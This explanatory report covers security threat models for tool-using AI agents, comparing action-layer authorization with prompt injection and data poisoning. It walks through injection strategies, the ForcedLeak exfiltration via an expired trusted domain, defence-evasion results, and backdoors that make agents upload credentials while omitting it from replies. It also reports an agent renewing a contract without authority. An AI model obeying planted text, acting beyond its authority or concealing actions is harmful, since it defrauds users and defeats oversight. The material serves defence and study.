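# The threat model for AI agents that take actions, compared with prompt injection and data poisoning

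## Agents, tool calls and the action layer

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions for reading or changing things on other systems. The model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal a person has set. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, the term has no settled definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

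An AI agent with tools can cancel an order, pay an invoice or wipe a database, so it can do harm through its actions as well as its text. One way to analyse that harm is to start from the action. For each action, the analyst asks which tool the agent called, with which parameters, for which principal (the person, organisation or program whose authority the action uses), under which version of the rules, with what approval, and for how long the authority was valid. Research on prompt injection and data poisoning starts instead from the inputs that shape the model's behaviour. Prompt injection is hostile text that a model reads at run time and follows as instructions. Data poisoning is tampering with the data that developers train a model on. It is debatable how far analysing actions can replace studying those inputs.

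### From goal to tool call

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary software, commonly known as a harness, that describes the available tools to the model and runs the ones it selects. Anthropic's developer documentation sets out the cycle for tools that run on the customer's side:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools.
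2. The model replies with one or more tool calls, and its reply carries a flag showing that it stopped in order to use a tool.
3. The harness runs the functions that the model named.
4. The harness sends the results back to the model, which continues from there.

The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Each tool call has a fixed form. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists its parts as an identifier for matching the result to the request, the tool's name, and an input that conforms to a schema. The schema specifies which parameters the tool accepts and their types.

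Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a program called a server offers tools to any compatible agent. The standard's section on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its understanding of the context and the user's prompts. The section recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

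The following example is invented and recurs throughout. A shop runs a support agent that can issue refunds. Acting on behalf of Dana, an employee, the agent calls a tool named `issue_refund` for order 4417, to return $180 to the card on file. Version 12 of the shop's refund policy sets a ceiling of $200 and requires approval for any refund above $100. An approver gives that approval at 10:02, and the authority to make the refund expires at 10:17. In MCP's format, the core of the call would look like this:

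```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order": "4417",
      "amount_usd": 180,
      "destination": "card_on_file"
    }
  }
}
```

Nothing in these lines identifies Dana, the policy or the approval. The payment software carries out the refund and returns a result, perhaps a confirmation number, which the harness passes to the model. If the call fails, for example because the amount is out of range, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends giving the model the error so it can adjust the parameters and try again.

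### Threat models for text and for actions

A threat model is a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom or what, how it could be harmed, and what the defender trusts without checking. These change once software executes an AI model's output.

A chatbot's output goes to a reader. If a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that $180 is on its way, the shop has a complaint to handle, but no money moves unless someone acts on the message. A threat model for a chatbot therefore concentrates on risks in the text, such as false statements, dangerous instructions and private information. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance written with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, draws a similar distinction between generative AI, which makes content for people to use or act on, and agentic AI, which can plan and act without human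 intervention.

With an agent, the things to protect include the money, records and accounts its tools can reach. Harm can come through any document, web page or tool result the model reads, since each can influence the next call. The defender's trust assumptions also change. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) assume that models are not malicious but are unreliable judges of what they may do. They treat a model's output as something for the authorization system to assess, never as the authorization itself. Harm can also occur without an attacker. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, an agent can cause harm while trying to fulfil a harmless request in a way the user did not intend.

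The scope of a threat model is partly a choice. Surapani and colleagues include calls made without sufficient authority, prompt injection, and actions that nobody can trace to a responsible person. They leave out tampering during training except where it directly affects authorization at run time, which excludes most data poisoning. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for corporate security teams, recommends a threat model that connects the task someone authorized, the inputs that can influence the agent, and the authority the agent can exercise.

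### What counts as an action

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, gives a formal definition. AARM is a specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they run. Its checks sit at the action layer, the boundary where a tool call becomes an operation on another system. An action is a request with six parts:

*a* = (*t*, *op*, *p*, *id*, *ctx*, *ts*)

For the refund, the parts would be as follows.

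- *t* is the target tool, here the payment system.
- *op* is the operation, here issuing a refund. MCP's single name `issue_refund` covers both the tool and the operation.
- *p* is the set of parameters: order 4417, $180, the card on file.
- *id* is the identity context, which has four layers: the human user (Dana), the service account whose credentials the agent uses, the particular agent session, and the role and privileges that go with each identity at that moment.
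- *ctx* is the session context: the original request, the actions so far, the data the agent has read, the results it has received, and the people and resources involved.
- *ts* is the timestamp.

The context is the least familiar part. In Errico's example, a user asks an agent to summarise third-quarter sales for the company's leadership. The agent queries the customer table and then tries to send an email with the subject "Customer Data" to an address at an outside partner. The email looks ordinary if judged only by its tool, operation and parameters, but the context shows that the agent has just read confidential personal data and that the user asked for something internal.

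Errico describes how the context grows with each step:

*C*ₙ = *C*ₙ₋₁ ∪ {*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ, *δ*ₙ}

After action *n*, the new context *C*ₙ is the old one plus the action *a*ₙ, its output *o*ₙ and a set of derived signals *δ*ₙ. These signals include the sensitivity of the data and a "semantic distance", which measures how far the agent has drifted from the original request. In the email example the distance is 0.72. The payment system can read an account name or an amount such as $180 directly from the call, but someone has to choose how to score drift and what threshold to act on. Errico aims to define what an AARM system must do, not to build one, so the example illustrates the idea without testing it.

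Surapani and colleagues use a similar notation that includes the chain of principals, the operation, its target and arguments, the scope of the delegated authority, the time and session, and evidence of provenance (where the content behind the request came from). Their definition of a tool invocation covers any model-mediated request that makes an outside system read, write, transmit or compute something. Reading a customer's record counts as an action under both definitions, even though it doesn't change the record.

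### Outputs, effects and reach

Errico distinguishes an action's output from its effect. The output is what the tool returns to the agent, such as a confirmation number. The effect is the change in the world, here $180 leaving the shop's account. The output usually goes back into the model's context and affects its next step, so the agent's only information about an effect may be a message describing it.

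A tool call's output may not match its effect. If a payment service completes a refund but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent receives an error and may pay the customer twice by trying again. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's author can label it as safe to call again with the same arguments. Other labels declare whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, and whether it deals with outside parties. For a tool with no labels, the standard assumes the riskier answer in each case. MCP's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) warn against relying too heavily on the labels, because a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. They recommend network controls or sandboxing (running the software in isolation) where someone needs a guarantee.

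Errico also classes effects as reversible, irreversible or cascading. Deleting a record is reversible if the system keeps it in a recovery folder, while sending an email is irreversible. A cascading effect sets off further changes in connected systems, as when a refund triggers a stock adjustment and an accounting entry. The categories overlap because each step in a cascade can itself be reversible or irreversible. Errico counts financial transfers as irreversible. The shop might persuade the customer to return the $180, but it can't simply take the payment back.

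Agents' tools increasingly modify things outside the agent. Stein (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026, and used a language model to sort them by function. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools directly modify something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, mainly because developers adopted general-purpose tools for operating a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

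These figures measure what developers install, which is an imperfect guide to what agents do. Action tools make up only 36% of published tools. Stein could match download figures to 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Stein also defines "action" more narrowly than Errico does, and classifies database queries, which Errico counts as actions, as perception.

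Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls that agents actually made through its public API, the service through which customers' software uses Claude. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Claude classified each call separately, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. The company could not tell whether some of the actions were simulations, and coding agents that make many small file edits account for a large share of the sample. Anthropic's result is compatible with Stein's. Agents have many tools that change things, but most of the changes they make seem to be small or recoverable. However, a low rate of irreversible actions is weak evidence of how much damage one of them could do.

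OpenAI's guide defines terms for estimating that damage across a whole deployment. The *reachable surface* is the systems and data an agent can access, the operations it can perform, and the places it can send things. The *effective blast radius* is the damage that could still happen with all the security controls working. The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result the agent can bring about before someone or something independent of it must make a further decision.

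The reachable surface of the shop's agent includes order records, customer details and the refund tool. If the payment software enforces the $200 ceiling, a request for $5,000 fails, and the effective blast radius shrinks. The maximum completed effect depends on the approval threshold, because the agent can refund up to $100 without approval and can do so repeatedly unless another rule limits the number of refunds. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read sensitive records, and the data could still leave by other permitted routes.

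### Deciding and enforcing

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. A valid password or access token establishes only identity, and much of the difficulty with agents comes from treating it as proof of authorization too.

OpenAI's guide illustrates the gap with an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. Its credential is genuine, and the vendor and amount may fall within its limits. The renewal is still unauthorized, because it commits the organisation to a new contract and nobody gave the agent that task. An employee would probably recognise the new commitment and ask before renewing. Conventional payment software would stop, since the renewal matches none of its rules. The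 agent may infer that renewing helps with its goal and go ahead.

Security engineers divide the work of authorization between a policy decision point, which compares a proposed action with the rules and returns an answer, and a policy enforcement point, which holds the action until the answer arrives and then lets it through or blocks it. Errico writes a policy *π* as a function from an action and its context to one of five answers:

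*π*: (*a*, *C*) → {ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY, STEP_UP, DEFER}

MODIFY changes the action before it runs. STEP_UP sends it to a person for approval, and DEFER suspends it until more information is available. Under version 12 of the shop's policy, a $250 refund gets DENY. Dana's $180 refund gets STEP_UP at 10:01, when nobody has yet approved it, and ALLOW at 10:03.

A correct decision has no effect if the action can bypass the enforcement point, so the location of that point matters. The Frontier Model Forum regards the harness as a natural place for control, because the agent's actions pass through it. OpenAI advises putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and gives the example of payment actions that enforce their own thresholds. OpenAI's placement covers more cases, because a check inside the payment service applies to every program that asks for a refund, while a check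 inside the shop's harness applies only to the calls that harness makes. Some calls never pass through the customer's harness. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a tool runs on the model provider's servers, execution has usually finished by the time the customer's application receives the call.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies call for a centralised policy decision point to approve or deny each action. They warn that if the check is made only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old approval.

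### The six questions

Each of the six questions about an action has a corresponding field in the refund example.

| Question | Field | Value in the example | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tool did the agent call? | Tool name | `issue_refund` | The tool call |
| With which parameters? | Arguments | Order 4417, $180, card on file | The tool call |
| For which principal? | Principal | Dana | The identity and delegation records |
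| Under which policy version? | Policy version | 12: ceiling of $200, approval above $100 | The authorization decision |
| With what approval? | Approval | Given at 10:02 for this refund | The approval record |
| For how long was the authority valid? | Expiry | 10:17 | The terms of the grant |

Changing any one field can change the verdict. The same refund at 10:20 would be unauthorized because the authority would have expired, and a refund of $210 at 10:05 would exceed the ceiling regardless of what the approver had said.

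The tool call specifies only the tool and its parameters. Errico's tuple adds the principal and the time of the request, but it has no field for the policy version, the approval or the expiry, because it describes what the agent asked for and those three facts concern the permission it received. Errico assigns part of that information to a separate receipt, a tamper-evident record of the action, its context, the decision and the outcome, including which policy matched and why. If the shop had changed the refund ceiling that morning, the policy's name alone would not settle a dispute about Dana's refund, so the receipt would also need the version number.

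OpenAI's list of the minimum evidence to keep about an agent's work overlaps with most of the table. It covers the initiating principal, the tool action and its destination, the relevant policy, and any required approvals. The list omits expiry, although OpenAI urges short-lived credentials elsewhere in the guide. It also includes the result of the action and its material effect, which the six questions leave out. The answers to those questions can establish that the agent had authority to refund $180 at 10:05, but the shop needs its payment records to find out whether the customer received the money once, twice or not at all.

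## Prompt injection: hostile text in what the agent reads

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker enters the hostile text personally, as when a customer tells a shop's support agent to ignore its refund policy. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves the text in something the agent will read later, such as a web page, an email or the notes on an order. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form in 2023. Indirect injection is the greater problem for agents because the attacker needs no access to the agent, which can read the hostile text while carrying out an employee's ordinary request.

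Jailbreaking also relies on carefully worded text, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from prompt injection by whose intentions the attack defeats. A jailbreaker is a user working against the model's designer, usually to obtain harmful content. In prompt injection, a hostile party works against the user, for example to steal private data or have the agent delete files. Direct injection doesn't fit this division neatly because the attacker is also the user. The example still differs from jailbreaking, since the customer isn't seeking forbidden content and the victim is the shop that deployed the agent.

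### One stream of tokens

A language model processes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The harness builds that sequence from the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned. Markers in the sequence show where each part came from, and developers train models to respect them. But the markers are themselves tokens, and no separate mechanism stops the model from treating a sentence in a document as a command.

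David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and badly written software runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents separate from the command, so the database engine never interprets them as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate, the model receives both the request and the hidden instructions as text to continue.

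Attackers exploit this by imitating the trusted parts of the sequence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks from a large public competition into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy was to plant text resembling the model's own reasoning. Other entrants forged the markers that separate messages, or wrote fake exchanges between the user and the assistant.

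### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this threat model controls some of the content the agent reads, but not the agent's code, the model's weights or the user's request. The attack happens after training, when the agent retrieves the content during a task.

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the threat precisely for agents built into automated workflows, such as those that review code. The attacker is an outsider with no special privileges, who can submit forms, send emails or post comments but can't edit or approve a workflow. The attack succeeds if this content causes the agent to use its legitimate capabilities to leak credentials, to read or change data that outsiders can't reach, or to send requests of the attacker's choosing to connected services. Sometimes the attacker's post starts the workflow. In other cases an authorized person has to start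 it, but reviewing the content first may not prevent the attack, because the attacker can hide instructions where people are unlikely to notice them, or change the content between the review and the moment the agent reads it.

Hostile text can reach an agent through many channels. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes the security of the company's browser agent, lists emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages. Criminals have begun to use some of these channels. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

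In the refund example, a customer could write a delivery note that looks like a shop rule requiring refunds for this order to go to a different card. When Dana asks the agent to handle order 4417, the agent reads the note and calls `issue_refund` with the wrong destination. The agent uses the tool Dana expected, and only a parameter value has changed.

Researchers differ on what counts as a successful attack. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email causes an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline.

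### ForcedLeak

ForcedLeak was a vulnerability in Agentforce, a Salesforce platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. The security company Noma reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it that September, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Noma's account, as relayed by The Hacker News (2025), has five steps:

1. An attacker fills in a Web-to-Lead form, which a company uses to collect details from potential customers, and puts instructions in the description field.
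2. An employee asks the agent to process the new lead.
3. The agent follows both the employee's request and the hidden instructions.
4. The agent queries the customer database for sensitive information about leads.
5. The information leaves in a request for an image from a domain that the attacker controls.

In the last step, described in software developer Simon Willison's *ForcedLeak*, the planted text made the agent include in its reply an image whose web address contained the leads' email addresses. Loading the image sent the data to the server that hosted the image. Salesforce's interface blocked images from untrusted sources, but its list of trusted sources still included a domain whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain, which was available for as little as $5, and the data appeared in their server logs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical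 Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the data at risk included customers' contact details, sales pipeline information and internal communications.

The answers to several of the six questions about an action would probably have looked normal. The agent used a database tool it was supposed to use, for an employee who was presumably entitled to see the records. The instruction came from a stranger who had no such right, a pattern security engineers call a confused deputy. The principal on record would still have been the employee. The policy version would have shown which list of trusted domains was in force, but not that the list was out of date.

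Checking the parameters would have had a better chance of stopping the leak. The domain would have passed, but a check on the full web address could have found customers' email addresses in it. If sending data outside the company had required approval, a person would also have seen the transfer, although the domain name shown would have been one associated with Salesforce. The clearest fault was that Salesforce continued to trust the domain after its registration had lapsed. An expiry date on the domain's entry in the trusted list could have prevented the leak.

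These checks would have helped only if they covered the image request, which was not an ordinary tool call. The agent wrote a link into its reply, and the interface fetched the image. Surapani and colleagues define a tool invocation broadly enough to include this step. Software that inspected only named tool calls would have checked the database query but not the image request that disclosed the data.

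Salesforce regained control of the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to web addresses outside an enforced list. Both measures restrict where data can go without making the model better at recognising hostile text. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly uses the case to argue that "the injection isn't the breach; the action is", and recommends fixed rules for deciding whether each action is permitted on its face. ForcedLeak is an awkward example because the destination was permitted, so such a rule would have stopped the leak only if someone had kept the list of permitted addresses accurate.

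### Defences on the input side

Input-side defences try to stop the model from receiving hostile text or from obeying it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used a fixed set of known attacks. The new tests used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. In the search-based version, a language model generates variations on an injection, the attacker's software scores the results, and the model then varies the more promising attempts.

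| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
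| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large computing budget, so their percentages measure what a sustained search can achieve rather than the chance that a single hostile email will work. Participants in an online competition collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

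Injections are hard to detect because they can succeed without looking hostile. The Protect AI detector missed a note claiming that company policy required staff to log calendar changes by deleting a temporary file. Whether the note is an attack depends on whether the company has such a policy, and the detector has no access to that information. David C warns against blocking known phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

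AI developers also train models to rank sources of instruction, so that a request from the user outweighs a command found in a web page. OpenAI has automated part of this training for its browser agent. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), writes an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator returns how the browser agent would reason and act, and the second model uses this to revise the attack. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that succeed. In one successful attack, an email contained instructions to resign. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

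OpenAI's method addresses one of the weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues report, which is that training against a fixed set of attacks fails once attackers adapt. They add that in earlier work on image recognition, only training that kept generating new attacks produced meaningful robustness.

### Success rates in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues analysed about 272,000 attack attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. A template stating that the model is in a simulation worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

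Participants knew more than most real attackers would, since they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to one turn. That is doubtful because the averages include failed attempts by inexperienced people, and a skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

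Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, had repeated it several times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It also helped to build a benchmark that Anthropic uses in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives these results from July 2026:

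| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not given | 43.9% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on the same benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios.

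The number of attempts matters as much as the model. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates on another Gray Swan test of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The most likely explanation is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail repeatedly in others. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor predictor of a persistent attacker's success. Most developers have published little beyond single-attempt rates. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only one had reported how success rises with the number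 of attempts.

Rates from different tests are also hard to compare. Opus 4.5 has a single-attempt rate of 0.5% in the competition and 4.7% on the later test, partly because the competition counted every weak attempt, while the later test used attacks that The Decoder describes as "very strong". Errors in test software can distort rates too. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a reported success rate of 62.8% against a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the hostile text never reached the model, and the scoring was faulty. The rate was zero after both problems were corrected.

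The low figures for Opus 5 also have limits. According to TechFeed, a technology news site, the July benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attacks prepared in advance can't adapt to a new model, which was Nasr and colleagues' main complaint about earlier tests. If the 129 browser trials were independent, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

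Evidence from outside these benchmarks is less encouraging. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. One target was Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on industrial paperwork such as customs classification and procurement, and 65.1% of 3,000 injection trials succeeded. Attacks that falsified information in the resulting document worked best, succeeding 74% to 97% of the time depending on the task. These trials measured corrupted documents, whereas the agent benchmarks measure harmful actions, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's. They suggest that a model that resists dramatic instructions, such as one to send money, may still let an attacker quietly change the facts it reports.

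### Whether better models can solve it

David C argues that the weakness is structural. Filters, markers and training all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL injection. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, calling the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and comparing it to scams aimed at people. Schneier thinks prevention is impossible in the general case but credits developers with rapid progress in specific cases.

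A reader's comment on Schneier's post objects that this impossibility is unproven. The commenter accepts that current models, which read a single stream of tokens, may always be open to some confusion about which tokens to trust, but thinks a different architecture might avoid it. The structural argument does depend on how models work today, and it would be much weaker if developers built a model that enforced the boundary between trusted and untrusted tokens.

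For existing models, the two sides are mostly answering different questions. A parameterised query protects against every input, including those nobody has thought of. The 2026 results show that training can greatly lower the success rate of the attacks that testers try. That may be enough for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check, but it is weaker protection for an agent that can move money, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

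David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who can inject text may be able to use every tool the agent has, and to constrain the agent's actions with fixed rules that don't depend on a language model. Some defences combine such rules with input screening. David C suggests that a task may not suit a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

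## Data poisoning: tampering with what the model learns from

Data poisoning alters what the model learns in training, whereas prompt injection leaves the model unchanged. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a strange string of characters, an ordinary word or a date, and without it the model behaves normally.

### From tampered example to triggered behaviour

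Attackers can poison the data a language model learns from during pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it then learns from a smaller set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant uses tools correctly.

Suppose the shop in the refund example fine-tunes a model on past support conversations and hires a dishonest contractor to prepare them. The attack could go as follows:

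1. The contractor copies some conversations in which the agent issues a refund. In each copy, the contractor adds the phrase "leave with the concierge" to the delivery note and changes the refund's destination to an accomplice's card.
2. The shop trains the model on the original and altered conversations together. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tool calls in the examples more likely. Only the phrase distinguishes the altered conversations, so the model learns to associate it with the accomplice's card.
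3. The shop tests the agent on ordinary orders. None of them contains the phrase, and the agent passes.
4. Months later, the accomplice places an order with the phrase in its delivery note. When Dana asks the agent to refund the order, the agent calls `issue_refund` with the wrong destination.

This delivery note contains only a harmless phrase, so a filter that looks for hostile instructions would find nothing. A prompt injection would have to include an instruction to change the destination.

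Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding agents, describe a backdoor with three components. A function *τ* adds the trigger to an input *x*, a function *π* turns the correct output *y* into the attacker's chosen output (the payload), and the poison rate *ρ* is the fraction of the training set that the attacker uses in this way. If *S* is the set of examples the attacker copies, the poisoned examples are:

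*D*ₚ = {(*τ*(*x*), *π*(*y*)) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *S*}

The attack success rate measures how often the trigger produces the payload, and the false-trigger rate measures how often the payload appears without it. An attacker wants a high success rate, a false-trigger rate near zero, and a model that otherwise performs as well as the original.

### The threat model

The attacker acts before deployment and has no control over the model afterwards. Because the change is in the weights, every copy of the model carries the backdoor, which can affect any user whose input contains the trigger. A prompt injection affects only the agents that read the hostile text.

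Some backdoors still require the attacker to act at run time. If the trigger is a rare string, someone has to put it where the agent will read it, much as in indirect prompt injection. A trigger such as a date or a common phrase can appear without the attacker's help.

Attackers differ in how much of the training they control. An outsider can publish web pages and hope that developers collect them for pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. The paper also considers infiltrated contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but notes that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less. An attacker who publishes an open-weight model, whose weights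 anyone can download, has the most control because they choose both the data and the training method. Users usually have only benchmark scores to judge such a model by.

### The number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. That would make larger models harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in October 2025.

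The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these got over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other 36, all from the two smaller sizes, got half or twice as much text per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

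According to Anthropic's account of the study, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it encountered the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of 50 or more as a successful attack.

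The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training data, therefore predicted success.

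Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Leading models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic adds that getting any chosen page into a training set is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

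### Backdoors that call tools

When the poisoned model is an agent, the payload can be a tool call. In an early demonstration, *BadAgent* (2024) fine-tuned small agents to download malicious software or buy a product the attacker chose. *Kerkoporta* and several other studies from 2026 extend the idea to newer models.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could plant such a backdoor through web text alone. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line. The payload was a command to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without tampering with the model again.

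Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked better than imitation transcripts of an agent obeying it. One document resembled a programmer's note about a routine fix and mentioned that a certain file path now triggers the download. When a request included a path containing the word "anthropic", the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of punctuation marks was a much weaker trigger, with a 10.5% success rate on the largest model.

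These results suggest that 250 documents is a poor estimate of how many it takes to poison an agent. In this study, a poison rate of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. In the one training run with 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the success rate fell to 1.4%. Hu and colleagues did not test the stronger file-path trigger at the lower rates, so the minimum number of documents for that attack is unknown.

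A model's publisher can install a more reliable backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on pairs of nearly identical conversations. The poisoned copy in each pair had a system date in 2026 and one extra tool call, which uploaded the user's credentials. When the date was in 2026, the models made the extra call on at least 99.6% of requests, nearly always alongside the call the user needed. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned the upload. The original model, shown the same call in its history, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. The poisoned models learned to omit the upload because the replies in their training data omitted it.

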